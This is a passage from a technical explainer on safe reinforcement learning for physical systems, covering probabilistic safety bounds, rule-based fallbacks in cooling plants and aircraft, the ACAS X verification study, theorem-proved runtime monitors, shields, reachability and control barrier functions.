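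probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps ≤ (η + cT)/ν.

The system can fail only if B rises from η to ν, which is unlikely if B rises slowly on average. With η at 0.02, ν at 1, c at 0.0001 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the probability of failure is at most 0.12. The algorithm estimates the average change in B from similar recorded steps, using a kernel to measure similarity, and adds a margin for estimation error.

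| Simulated task | Training steps | Violations during training | Lower bound on the trained policy's probability of safety | Average cost per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 0.643 | 7.8 |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 0.572 | 18.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 0.915 | 0 |
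| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.872 | 0 |

The lower bound applies only to the trained policy. During training, the four-legged "ant" committed about one violation for every six steps. One reason is that the published algorithm corrects an action only when the state is already unsafe, so it helps the agent recover but does little to keep it from entering unsafe states. The counts also depend on where the designer sets the safety limit. When Majumdar and colleagues lowered the minimum permitted height of the one-legged hopper from 0.8 to 0.7 metres, violations in that experiment fell from 3,745 to none.

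The last two columns show the difference between a probabilistic guarantee and an observed failure rate. The trained ant had no violations in testing, but its guarantee allows it to fail in up to 27% of episodes. The average costs in the paper are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests five test episodes per task. A policy that failed in 27% of episodes would still have about a 20% chance of completing five without a violation, so neither the tests nor the guarantee can rule out a failure rate that high.

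The guarantee covers far more episodes than anyone could test, but only if its assumptions hold. The main one is that the kernel can represent the true dynamics. If it can't, Majumdar and colleagues say, the guarantee applies to the best approximation that the kernel can represent. The bounds also depend on c, which has to cover the worst state, but the paper's formula for c takes a minimum over states instead. This may be a misprint, but if the code does the same, the bounds in the table could be too optimistic.

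### Staying safe in many possible worlds

Vignola and colleagues handle uncertainty by generating many candidate versions of the dynamics. A new policy has to stay within the cost budget, with some margin, in every one of them. If there are enough candidates, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth, so a policy that is safe in all of them should also be safe in reality. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. As with SOOPER, this limits average cost but doesn't rule out individual accidents.

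Vignola and colleagues replace SOOPER's exploration bonus with a requirement that each policy encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the best expected reward already meets it.

The number of candidates the proof needs depends on B, the assumed limit on how far the true dynamics differ from the initial model. For a system with four state variables, a B of 3 and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives nearly 200 million candidates, leaving out a further term that increases the number. Doubling B raises the number above 10³¹. If the designer sets B too low, the true dynamics may lie outside the limit, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

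Vignola and colleagues describe their formula as a conservative worst case, and they used 30 candidates in these experiments. In their main simulated tests, they also generated the candidates with a faster procedure that the theory does not cover. The agent never exceeded its cost limit in five runs on each of two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. A version that used only the average prediction exceeded the limit on both tasks.

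For a real race car, they replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, and they state that the theorems do not apply to this version. They first trained the networks on 25,000 steps of driving by a safe but slow policy. Over three runs of 75 episodes each, the car improved on that policy, and its average cost stayed within a budget that allowed light contact with the tyres. The evidence that the car is safe is therefore its record over these 225 episodes, which cannot show what would happen on a more slippery floor. The theorem, if it applied, would cover any floor that kept the dynamics within the limit B.

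## Are hand-written rules and fallback controllers enough?

Engineers often know a lot about what can go wrong before an agent starts acting, and they can write this knowledge into rules that override the agent. These rules can forbid certain actions, set limits on measured quantities, and hand control to a fallback policy in an emergency. Learning controllers in working buildings and data centres already use such rules, so some of the evidence comes from months of normal operation.

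### What the engineer has to foresee

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent called BCOOLER that ran the chiller plants at two sites, which make cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 settings, such as the target temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run, and it earned more reward the less energy the plant used. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings.

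An action constraint might keep a chiller's target temperature between 40 and 52 °F. Software can check each command before sending it, so the agent can never break the rule. But the engineer has to know beforehand which settings are harmful, and in what conditions.

A limit on a sensor reading, such as a maximum water temperature of 45 °F, doesn't require a list of harmful settings. Someone still has to choose the right quantity and threshold, and the agent has to predict which actions would exceed it. BCOOLER kept a candidate action only if

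μ + ασ ≤ u,

where u is the limit, μ is the highest reading that ten neural networks predict on average for the next 15 minutes, σ measures how much the networks disagree, and α was set to 1. If μ is 44.2 °F and σ is 0.5, the total is 44.7 and the action stays. If σ is 1, the total is 45.2 and the agent discards it. From up to 100,000 candidates, BCOOLER usually took the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. Luo and colleagues preferred this filter to penalties partly because they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. The filter works only as well as the predictions, so it can't guarantee that readings stay within their limits.

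A fallback policy has to work from whatever state the learner leaves the system in, so the engineer has to foresee those states and decide how early the fallback must take over.

### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for such a takeover is *Simplex*, which dates from the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally runs the system, a simpler high-assurance controller that keeps it safe, and a decision module. The module switches to the high-assurance controller when the high-performance controller's actions may lead to danger, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

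The high-performance controller can be a learner because the safety argument doesn't depend on it. Engineers traditionally certify the other two parts, the switch and the fallback controller, in advance, as *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. Simplex is therefore ad hoc only when nobody has proved that the switch and the fallback controller work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds its runtime safety layer on Simplex, because testing and verification before deployment cannot anticipate every situation.

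The hard part is deciding when to switch, because the fallback has to take over while a crash is still avoidable. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car approaching a wall. With speed v and maximum braking b, the car can stop within a distance d only if

v² ≤ 2bd.

At 30 metres per second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the fallback has to take over at least 56 metres from the wall. On a wet road that halves the braking, it needs 112 metres. If the engineer allowed only for dry roads, the fallback would brake as designed and the car would still hit the wall at about 21 metres per second. (A rule that fixes the gap to the car ahead has a related flaw, since the safe gap depends on speed.)

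Another option is to simulate the fallback controller from the current state and switch to it before the simulation shows it failing. This adapts better to changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues note that long simulations are more sensitive to noise.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a fallback of this kind, has saved lives. It takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Here the system overrode a human pilot, but the design would be the same for a learning agent.

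The conditions for using this simple manoeuvre are complicated. It must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, the system could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. An engineer had to think of each of these exceptions. The designers also could not simply make the system more cautious. One pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, so the designers aimed for it to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

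### Cooling systems in use

Google made early large-scale use of such rules around a learned controller in its data centres. Its 2016 system recommended cooling settings, which operators applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that applied the settings directly. This system discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against constraints written by the operators. The local control system then checked each command against its own constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, the controls moved automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the conventional rules at any time. They confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, which gave up some savings for safety, but savings still averaged about 30%.

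*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe BCOOLER's core algorithm as similar to the one used in the data centres. Whether the system used reinforcement learning or predictive control, hand-written rules surrounded a controller that had learned its predictions from data.

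BCOOLER was tested on a university campus and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site it alternated daily with Trane's conventional controller for three months, and it saved about 9% of the energy on the campus and about 13% in the other building. The conventional controller took over if BCOOLER violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or had no permitted action left. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off. After any of these events, a person at Trane had to turn it back on.

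Writing the rules was a large part of the work. The building managers could easily say whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every constraint in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, so on some steps no action satisfied them all. Others forbade actions that the conventional controller routinely took. Engineers had to find these cases and relax the rules. BCOOLER kept sensor readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the conventional controller did.

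The most recent of these deployments put more of its safety knowledge into the reward. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on past operating data and ran it for over 2,000 hours during 2024 in a commercial data centre in China. For each temperature sensor in the aisles that supply cold air to the servers, the reward included a penalty proportional to

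ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)),

where T is the reading and ρ is the safety threshold. The logarithm is about 0.007 at five degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 5 at five degrees above it. This is a soft constraint, but the operator added a firmer precaution by letting the policy control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room at first, then 6, and finally all of them. The policy cut the energy used for cooling, relative to the servers' own use, by 14% to 21%, with no safety violations.

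Zhan and colleagues compared their policy with other methods on a small 22-server test system. Two of the other learning methods used less energy but broke the temperature limit, so the clean record in the data centre doesn't mean that every learning method would have been safe there. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives the risk of unsafe temperatures as a reason for training offline in a simulator. *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a further stage before deployment, in which the agent receives live data but its decisions are only logged and compared with those of the existing controls.

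### What 2,000 safe hours can show

If a system runs for 2,000 hours without a violation, its true rate could still be as high as one violation per 670 hours, or about 13 a year, at the 95% confidence level. This bound assumes that the hours are independent and typical of future use. For part of the time, conventional controllers were running 7 of the 11 units in the room.

For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite the commercial aviation standard, which treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if its probability is no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this rate by testing alone would require a single machine to run without failure for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

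Longer tests also help little if they miss the dangerous conditions. Both BCOOLER trials took place between the hot and cold seasons, so they provide little evidence about chiller failures during hot weather with high demand. In those conditions, the equipment runs close to its maximum capacity, and a failure would leave much less room for error.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in cooling than in collision avoidance. The agent acts every few minutes, small violations are often tolerable, and the conventional controller can usually take over. An aircraft may have 20 seconds to avoid a collision, and a wrong instruction uses up some of that time.

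### ACAS X

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. It tells pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either, so that two aircraft don't come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Its designers modelled encounters probabilistically, as a Markov decision process. They penalised near-collisions heavily and each alert lightly, so that the system would not disturb pilots needlessly. A computer then calculated the best advice for every state on a grid and stored the scores in a table.

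This uses the same mathematics as reinforcement learning, but no agent learned it by trial and error, and all the knowledge of danger came from the engineers' model and cost function. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, checked the result against a separate model. For each advisory, they worked out where the other aircraft, the intruder, could be without any risk of a near-collision.

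Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In the model, the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches that speed. The slowest permitted response traces a curve followed by a straight line, and every other permitted path lies on or above it. If an intruder always stays far enough below this path, or far enough to the side, the two aircraft are safe whichever permitted path the pilot takes. The researchers proved this kind of claim in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

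They then compared the safe regions with version 13 of the ACAS X table. In one encounter, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching head-on at 200 feet per second, so they will meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 33.

- If the pilot keeps climbing, the aircraft gains 660 feet by the time they meet. The intruder has come down to 100 feet above the starting height, so they pass 560 feet apart.
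- The table's advice is "Do Not Climb". If the pilot levels off at once, at a quarter of g, the aircraft gains only about 68 feet. They meet with about 32 feet between them.

The table covers about 648 billion states, and checking them took ten computers about eight days. Jeannin and colleagues ran two tests. An advisory passed the stricter test if it would prevent a near-collision when the pilot followed it indefinitely. In the other test, a later advisory could correct the first. They counted a state as a disagreement only if the table's advice failed the test and some other advisory would have passed. The ranges below come from 16 sets of assumptions about how quickly and how sharply the pilot responds.

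| Test | States checked | Disagreements | States where no advisory passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed indefinitely | About 196 billion | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Safe if a later advisory can correct it | 648 billion | 31.6–898.7 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The figure of 196 billion is doubtful. It refers to states with no earlier advisory in force, but given the table's dimensions, there should be only about 20 billion of those. That is too few to contain the other two totals in that row. The share of disagreements in the stricter test is therefore unclear, but in the other test it was between 0.005% and 0.14%.

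These figures are shares of the table, not of flights, and many disagreements are not real dangers. ACAS X deliberately delays some alerts, and when the researchers simulated encounters based on disagreements from the stricter test, the full system resolved many of them with later advice. The conditions in both tests are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so some advice that fails them is safe.

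In other respects the study was too lenient. It assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and an intruder that never turns or changes its vertical speed. It checked the grid points but not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later partly relaxed these assumptions by treating an encounter as a game in which the two pilots decide independently.

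The disagreements in the second test are more worrying, because a later advisory may not be able to correct them. In one example, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. They are closing slowly, so they will be near each other for several seconds. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. By the time the pilot can respond to a second advisory, even the fastest descent that ACAS X can request is too slow to get clear. An initial instruction to climb would have worked. The danger comes from the combination of a descending intruder and a slow approach, neither of which is unusual on its own.

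Jeannin and colleagues turned disagreements from the second test into short test encounters and shared them with the ACAS X designers. The designers had already found the "Do Not Climb" problem through simulation and were addressing it in a later revision, so the study doesn't show that a proof was needed to find it. Platzer still used the same example in *Safe AI for CPS*, a talk on work with Fulton, leading up to an argument for provably safe reinforcement learning. The proof did add a check of every state in the table against a standard that did not come from the designers' own model.

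### Cheap rules and missing rules

The ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates part of the process. An operator can write a temperature limit in a minute, and anyone on site can read it. Readability matters in practice, as with the F-16 system, which pilots trusted partly because its manoeuvre matched their training. Rules also let an operator start with wide margins and relax them later, as Google planned to do. A proof about a chiller plant would need a model of the plant. Luo and colleagues wanted to avoid such models because someone would have to build and maintain one for every building.

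But a set of rules is harder to check than any single rule. BCOOLER's 83 constraints form 3,403 pairs and 91,881 groups of three, far more than a building manager could review. The engineers noticed conflicting rules when the agent ran out of permitted actions, and a comparison with the conventional controller revealed rules that were too strict. There is no such sign of a missing rule until the plant reaches the state that the rule should have covered.

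An agent that optimises is also more likely to reach that state. At one site, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water could be no warmer than 45 °F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the supply reading exactly to the limit. This was safe if the chiller's sensor was wrong. If the supply sensor was reading low, the water was 2 °F too warm even though every rule appeared to hold. A conventional controller that set the chiller to 45 °F would have kept a margin by accident. Rules that have worked for years with a cautious controller may therefore not be enough for a learner that saves energy by operating at their limits.

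Hand-written rules seem adequate for cooling, where errors develop slowly and a tested fallback is nearly always available. The case for proof is stronger where a wrong action cannot be undone in time. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the learner, since, as Hobbs and colleagues note, verifying a safety layer gets no harder as the controller inside it becomes more complex. Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a verified fallback controller that grew out of the aircraft collision work. They also found that a fallback and a learner with different aims can interfere with each other, so that the vehicle stays safe but makes little progress towards its goal.

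## How does a verified safe policy constrain a learning agent?

Fulton and Platzer call their method for constraining a learning agent *Justified Speculative Control*. An engineer must first prove that a model of the controller and the physics is safe. The verified policy and the runtime monitors both come from that model.

### The car as a formula

The engineer writes the model in *differential dynamic logic*, the language of KeYmaera X (the theorem prover from the ACAS X study). In this language, a safety claim has the form

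init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe.

Here "ctrl" is the controller's decision and "plant" is the motion that follows it. The star means the pair repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". So the formula means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", every run ends in a state that satisfies "safe".

For the car, "safe" means that the gap is at least zero. The plant consists of the equations for gap and relative speed, which run for at most T seconds before the next decision. A run may stop at any point in that period, so the claim also covers the moments between decisions. The controller has three options:

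- It may always brake.
- It may accelerate if the gap and relative speed pass a test.
- It may hold the relative speed if that speed is zero.

The model does not specify how the controller chooses when it has several options, so the proof has to cover every choice, including foolish ones. This later allows a learner to make the choice.

### When is it safe to accelerate?

Suppose the gap is closing at v metres per second. Braking lowers the closing speed by b each second, and accelerating raises it by a. If the car accelerates for one full period, it uses up vT + aT²/2 metres of the gap. It is then closing at v + aT, and needs another (v + aT)²/(2b) metres to brake to the leader's speed. So the model permits acceleration only if

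gap ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

Let b be 5, a be 2 and T be 1 second. If the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the car closes 11 metres while accelerating and 14.4 while braking, so it needs a gap of at least 25.4 metres. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, it needs at least 10.9 metres.

Suppose an engineer uses the rule "accelerate if the gap exceeds 15 metres", and the gap is 16 metres. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, accelerating for one second leaves a gap of 10 metres, and the car needs 4.9 metres to brake. At a closing speed of 10, it leaves 5 metres when the car needs 14.4, and the cars collide at a relative speed of nearly 10 metres per second. The car would have avoided this collision by braking immediately instead of accelerating, since it needed only 10 metres to brake at that point.

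A higher threshold does not solve the problem, because a fixed limit of 25.4 metres is too short at a closing speed of 12, which requires 32.6 metres, and longer than necessary at 5. Accelerating whenever the gap exceeds the current braking distance is also unsafe. At a closing speed of 10 and a gap of 12 metres, that rule permits acceleration, which leaves the car 1 metre behind the leader and closing at 12. Neither rule can therefore be proved safe in this model.

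Under this formula, the required gap is smaller when the controller decides more often. At a closing speed of 10, it falls from 25.4 metres with one decision a second to 11.4 metres with ten. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of the same form for a train that must stop before the end of its assigned stretch of track.

### Why an invariant is enough

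The proof uses an *invariant* to cover every journey. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start, implies safety, and stays true after every round of decision and motion. For the car, the invariant is that the gap is at least the current braking distance, v²/(2b).

The model requires this at the start, and it implies safety because a braking distance is never negative. Each of the three options also preserves it. Braking shortens the gap and the braking distance by the same amount. Holding a relative speed of zero changes neither. Accelerating shortens the gap and lengthens the braking distance, but the test ensures that the gap is still long enough at the end of the period. (A little calculus shows that it is then long enough throughout.)

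In the example, a car with a gap of 25.4 metres accelerates for a second and ends up 14.4 metres behind the leader, which equals its braking distance. After a second of braking, the gap and the braking distance are both 4.9 metres. When the car matches the leader's speed, the gap is zero. The model's definition of safety allows this, so in practice a designer would add a margin.

This reasoning works for any system in which each approved action leads only to states that have another approved action. Krasowski and colleagues prove the general version with a short induction. In the car model, braking is always available, so the agent never runs out of approved actions.

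### Two monitors and a restricted learner

ModelPlex, an algorithm in KeYmaera X, converts the verified model into arithmetic checks that a computer can evaluate while the car is driving. The *controller monitor* takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns true if the modelled controller could have chosen that action. The *model monitor* takes the previous state, the action and the new state, and returns true if the model allows that change. For example, if the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, a second of acceleration should leave a gap of 19 metres closing at 12 metres per second. If the sensors measure 17 metres, the model monitor returns false.

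The learning loop has four steps:

1. Check the last step with the model monitor. At the start there is nothing to check, so it returns true.
2. If it returns true, remove every action that fails the controller monitor and let the learner choose from the rest.
3. If it returns false, let the learner choose any action.
4. Carry out the action, observe the result, update the learner and repeat.

(The published pseudocode never updates its record of the last action, but the formal definition behind the theorem does.)

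When the gap is 16 metres and closing at 10, the verified policy allows only braking. At 30 metres, the learner may brake or accelerate, and it finds out by trial and error which earns more reward.

The safety theorem guarantees that every state the agent reaches during learning is safe if two conditions hold. The safety formula must have a proof, and the model must be accurate, which means that whenever the modelled controller permits an action, the real result is one that the modelled physics allows. The argument is the same induction as before. The agent starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, the controller monitor permits only actions that preserve it, and the real world responds as the model allows.

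The theorem holds for any reward and any learning algorithm. A Q-learning agent that acts at random on one step in ten chooses those random actions from the approved ones, so even its first steps are safe. If the designer also supplies a fallback policy known to be safe, the result extends to the policy extracted after training. The monitors don't depend on how the controller works inside. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies ModelPlex to a neural network that drives on a highway and treats the network as a black box.

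A fixed model may have to assume very weak brakes, so the learner has to drive more slowly than necessary. Feng and colleagues prove safety for a whole range of possible values, and narrow the range with measurements taken while the system runs. Suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second and the controller can initially count on braking of only 0.4 metres per second squared. It must allow 500 metres to stop. If measurements later show that the brakes can manage at least 0.8, it needs only 250. The proof requires that narrowing the range never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Because the measurements are noisy, this guarantee is probabilistic.

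### Shields from games

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) have a computer work out the permitted actions. They call the component that restricts the agent to these actions a shield. One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

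The computer treats this as a game in which the controller sets the valve and an opponent chooses the flows. It first marks the states that break a rule. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the game into a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the *winning region*. The shield allows an action only if the game stays in this region however the opponent responds.

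If the valve opens at 94 litres, as much as 6 litres could flow in over the next three seconds while nothing flows out, which would fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing it at 3 litres could empty the tank in three seconds, so the valve has to stay open until the level reaches 4 litres. An engineer could work out both limits by hand, but even this small game has 602 states, and longer lists of rules interact in ways that are easy to miss.

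The winning region is an invariant that is computed automatically. It is also as permissive as possible, because the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour that the model allows could then break a rule.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes Justified Speculative Control as a related idea that arose independently. A theorem prover handles gap and speed as continuous quantities, and a, b and T can be any positive numbers, so a single proof covers cars with different brakes. However, someone usually has to find the invariant. Solving a game doesn't require that insight, but the basic method needs a finite list of states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, which may still be too few for real applications. Designers can shrink a model by leaving out whatever does not affect safety,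 such as a delivery drone's destination.

### What if some risk is unavoidable?

A drone may be unable to rule out a collision with an aircraft that flies erratically. An absolute shield would then have no safe action to allow. For each action, a *probabilistic shield* calculates the lowest probability of failure that the agent could still achieve after taking it, and allows the action if that probability is below a threshold. In one test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava, and a threshold of 1% or 0.1% determines how far from the lava it has to stay.

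Könighofer and colleagues illustrate a problem with this approach. On each of four steps, an agent can take a safe action or one that fails with probability 10%, and the total probability of failure must not exceed 10%. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still act safely from then on. An agent that takes the risky action on all four steps fails with probability 34%.

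No shield can enforce such a limit without sometimes interfering with a safe policy, even if it keeps track of past risks, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a button that causes certain failure, and the limit is 50%. A policy that presses the button in only one room is within the limit, while a policy that presses it in both always fails. The shield observes only the room the agent is in, so it cannot tell which policy the agent is following. It has to block the button in at least one room, which interferes with a safe policy that presses only that button.

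Heck and colleagues respond with shields that are safe but not maximally permissive. One shield is designed for the worst case in everything it does not observe, and in tests it was about as restrictive as an absolute shield. Other shields start strict and become more permissive as they process recorded histories.

Another approach enlarges the state on which the agent acts. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) uses this to guarantee a strict limit on the probability of failure, in training and in use, when the safety-relevant dynamics are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to uncertain transition probabilities and proves that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This result is probably compatible with Heck and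 colleagues' theorem, though it appears to contradict it, because the theorem covers shields that observe only the agent's past choices, whereas an enlarged state can also carry information about how much risk the policy may take in each branch.

### Reachable sets

Control engineers approach the problem geometrically. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) distinguishes the *failure set*, the states where failure has already happened, from the *backward reachable tube*, the states where failure has become inevitable. For the car, the failure set contains every state where the gap is below zero, and the tube contains every state where the gap is shorter than the braking distance.

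Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from optimal control, computes the tube by working backwards from failure. Like a game solver, it treats disturbances as an opponent, but it works in continuous time. Suppose the car ahead may also brake, so the follower can count on reducing the closing speed by only 3 metres per second each second instead of 5. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the tube then extends to 16.7 metres instead of 10. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the result as a function of the state that is negative where failure is unavoidable and zero or positive elsewhere.

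The states outside the tube form the *maximal safe set*, the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) uses this idea to unify the field. Provably correct methods of this kind all find a set of failure-free states that the system can remain in, and intervene before the system leaves it. The car's invariant and the water tank's winning region are both such sets.

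They are difficult to compute. With 100 grid points for each variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, while a drone with twelve variables would need 10²⁴. Neural networks can approximate the answer in higher dimensions, but *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) notes that the approximations carry no formal guarantee. Working forwards during operation takes less computation. For each proposed action, the computer calculates a set that contains every state that might result, and checks that the system could stay safe from all of them. According to Feng and colleagues, most such methods check only a limited time ahead.

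### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* replaces the search through future states with a condition on the present one. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The controller must then keep the rate of change of h above a limit:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h can shrink towards zero but never pass it.

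*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applied this to adaptive cruise control. It required a minimum time gap τ between the cars, so h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the leader and v is the follower's speed. Suppose τ is 2 seconds, α is 0.5 per second, and the follower is driving at 20 metres per second behind a leader driving at 15.

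| Distance to the leader | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 | 0 |
| 40 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² (the car must brake) |

If a learner proposes an action that violates the safety condition, a filter replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the condition. When the control input enters the system's equations linearly, as is common, finding that action is a quadratic program that a computer can solve many times a second. For adaptive cruise control, Ames and colleagues made the time gap to the car ahead a hard constraint and the driver's preferred speed a soft one, so the car drives slower than the driver prefers when the two conflict.

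The hard part is finding a function h that works with the machine's real limits. If the vehicle 40 metres ahead is stationary, the condition requires braking at 10 metres per second squared. A car that can brake at only 8 cannot satisfy it, even though it could stop in 25 metres, so this h is not a valid barrier for that car. For linear systems, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give tests that establish in advance whether the filter will always have a solution. *Physical AI* recommends a separate fallback for when the calculation fails, and notes that even a correct filter needs up-to-date estimates of the state.

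### Replace, project or mask?

Once a method can distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, there are three ways to restrict the agent to the safe ones. Suppose a car can choose any setting from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s². When the gap is 22.6 metres and closing at 10 m/s, any setting up to an acceleration of 1 m/s² is safe to apply for the next second, but the learner would choose 2 m/s².

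- *Action replacement* substitutes another safe action, either a fixed emergency response such as full braking or a random choice from the safe range.
- *Action projection* substitutes the nearest safe action, in this case an acceleration of 1.
- *Action masking* removes the unsafe settings beforehand, so the learner can choose only from the safe range.

Krasowski and colleagues classify Justified Speculative Control as masking. Masking requires knowing every safe action in every state, which is easy for a car with three actions but difficult when actions are continuous. Replacement only requires the computer to check the proposed action and have one safe alternative ready.

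The choice also affects what the agent learns. Projection turns many different proposals into the same action at the edge of the safe range, so the agent tries that action far more often than the others. Replacing unsafe actions with full braking has a similar effect. Random replacement spreads the agent's experience more evenly but makes it harder for the agent to act on what it has learned. Masking keeps the same exploration rule but applies it to fewer actions. With masking, the Q-learning update should also ignore blocked actions when it estimates the value of the next state.

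When replacement or projection changes the agent's action, the designer has to decide whether the algorithm records the proposed action or the executed one. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 2 and the car accelerates at 1, the algorithm can record the result with either value, and it can also penalise the unsafe proposal. Krasowski and colleagues expect recording the executed action to suit algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour, and recording the proposed action to suit those that learn only from their current policy.

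If the algorithm credits the reward to the action the agent proposed, the agent may come to rate an unsafe action highly, because the shield has always replaced it with a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training. Even penalising unsafe proposals doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid them. A masked agent has never tried the blocked actions, so its estimates of their value are meaningless, which matters if someone later removes the mask.

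### What changes when a proof replaces trust?

If an engineer wrote down the correct acceleration test from experience and never proved it, a learner restricted by that test would behave exactly like one restricted by the verified version. When a rule is already correct, proving it changes only the reason for relying on it.

Confidence in a trusted policy rests on the engineer's judgement and a record of past use, which covers only the situations that have come up. For a verified policy, one proof establishes that the permitted actions keep the modelled car safe in every modelled situation. A second proof, from ModelPlex, establishes that the model permits any action the controller monitor accepts. The safety theorem then extends the guarantee to any learner that obeys the monitors. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a further step, in which a series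 of theorem provers verifies the program that runs on the machine, removing the risk that a programmer copies a correct formula wrongly.

Fulton and Platzer contrast this with Simplex, which they say carries over a controller but not the proof about it. The contrast is weaker where engineers have already certified the Simplex switch and fallback. Even then, the two designs differ in how much freedom they leave the learner.

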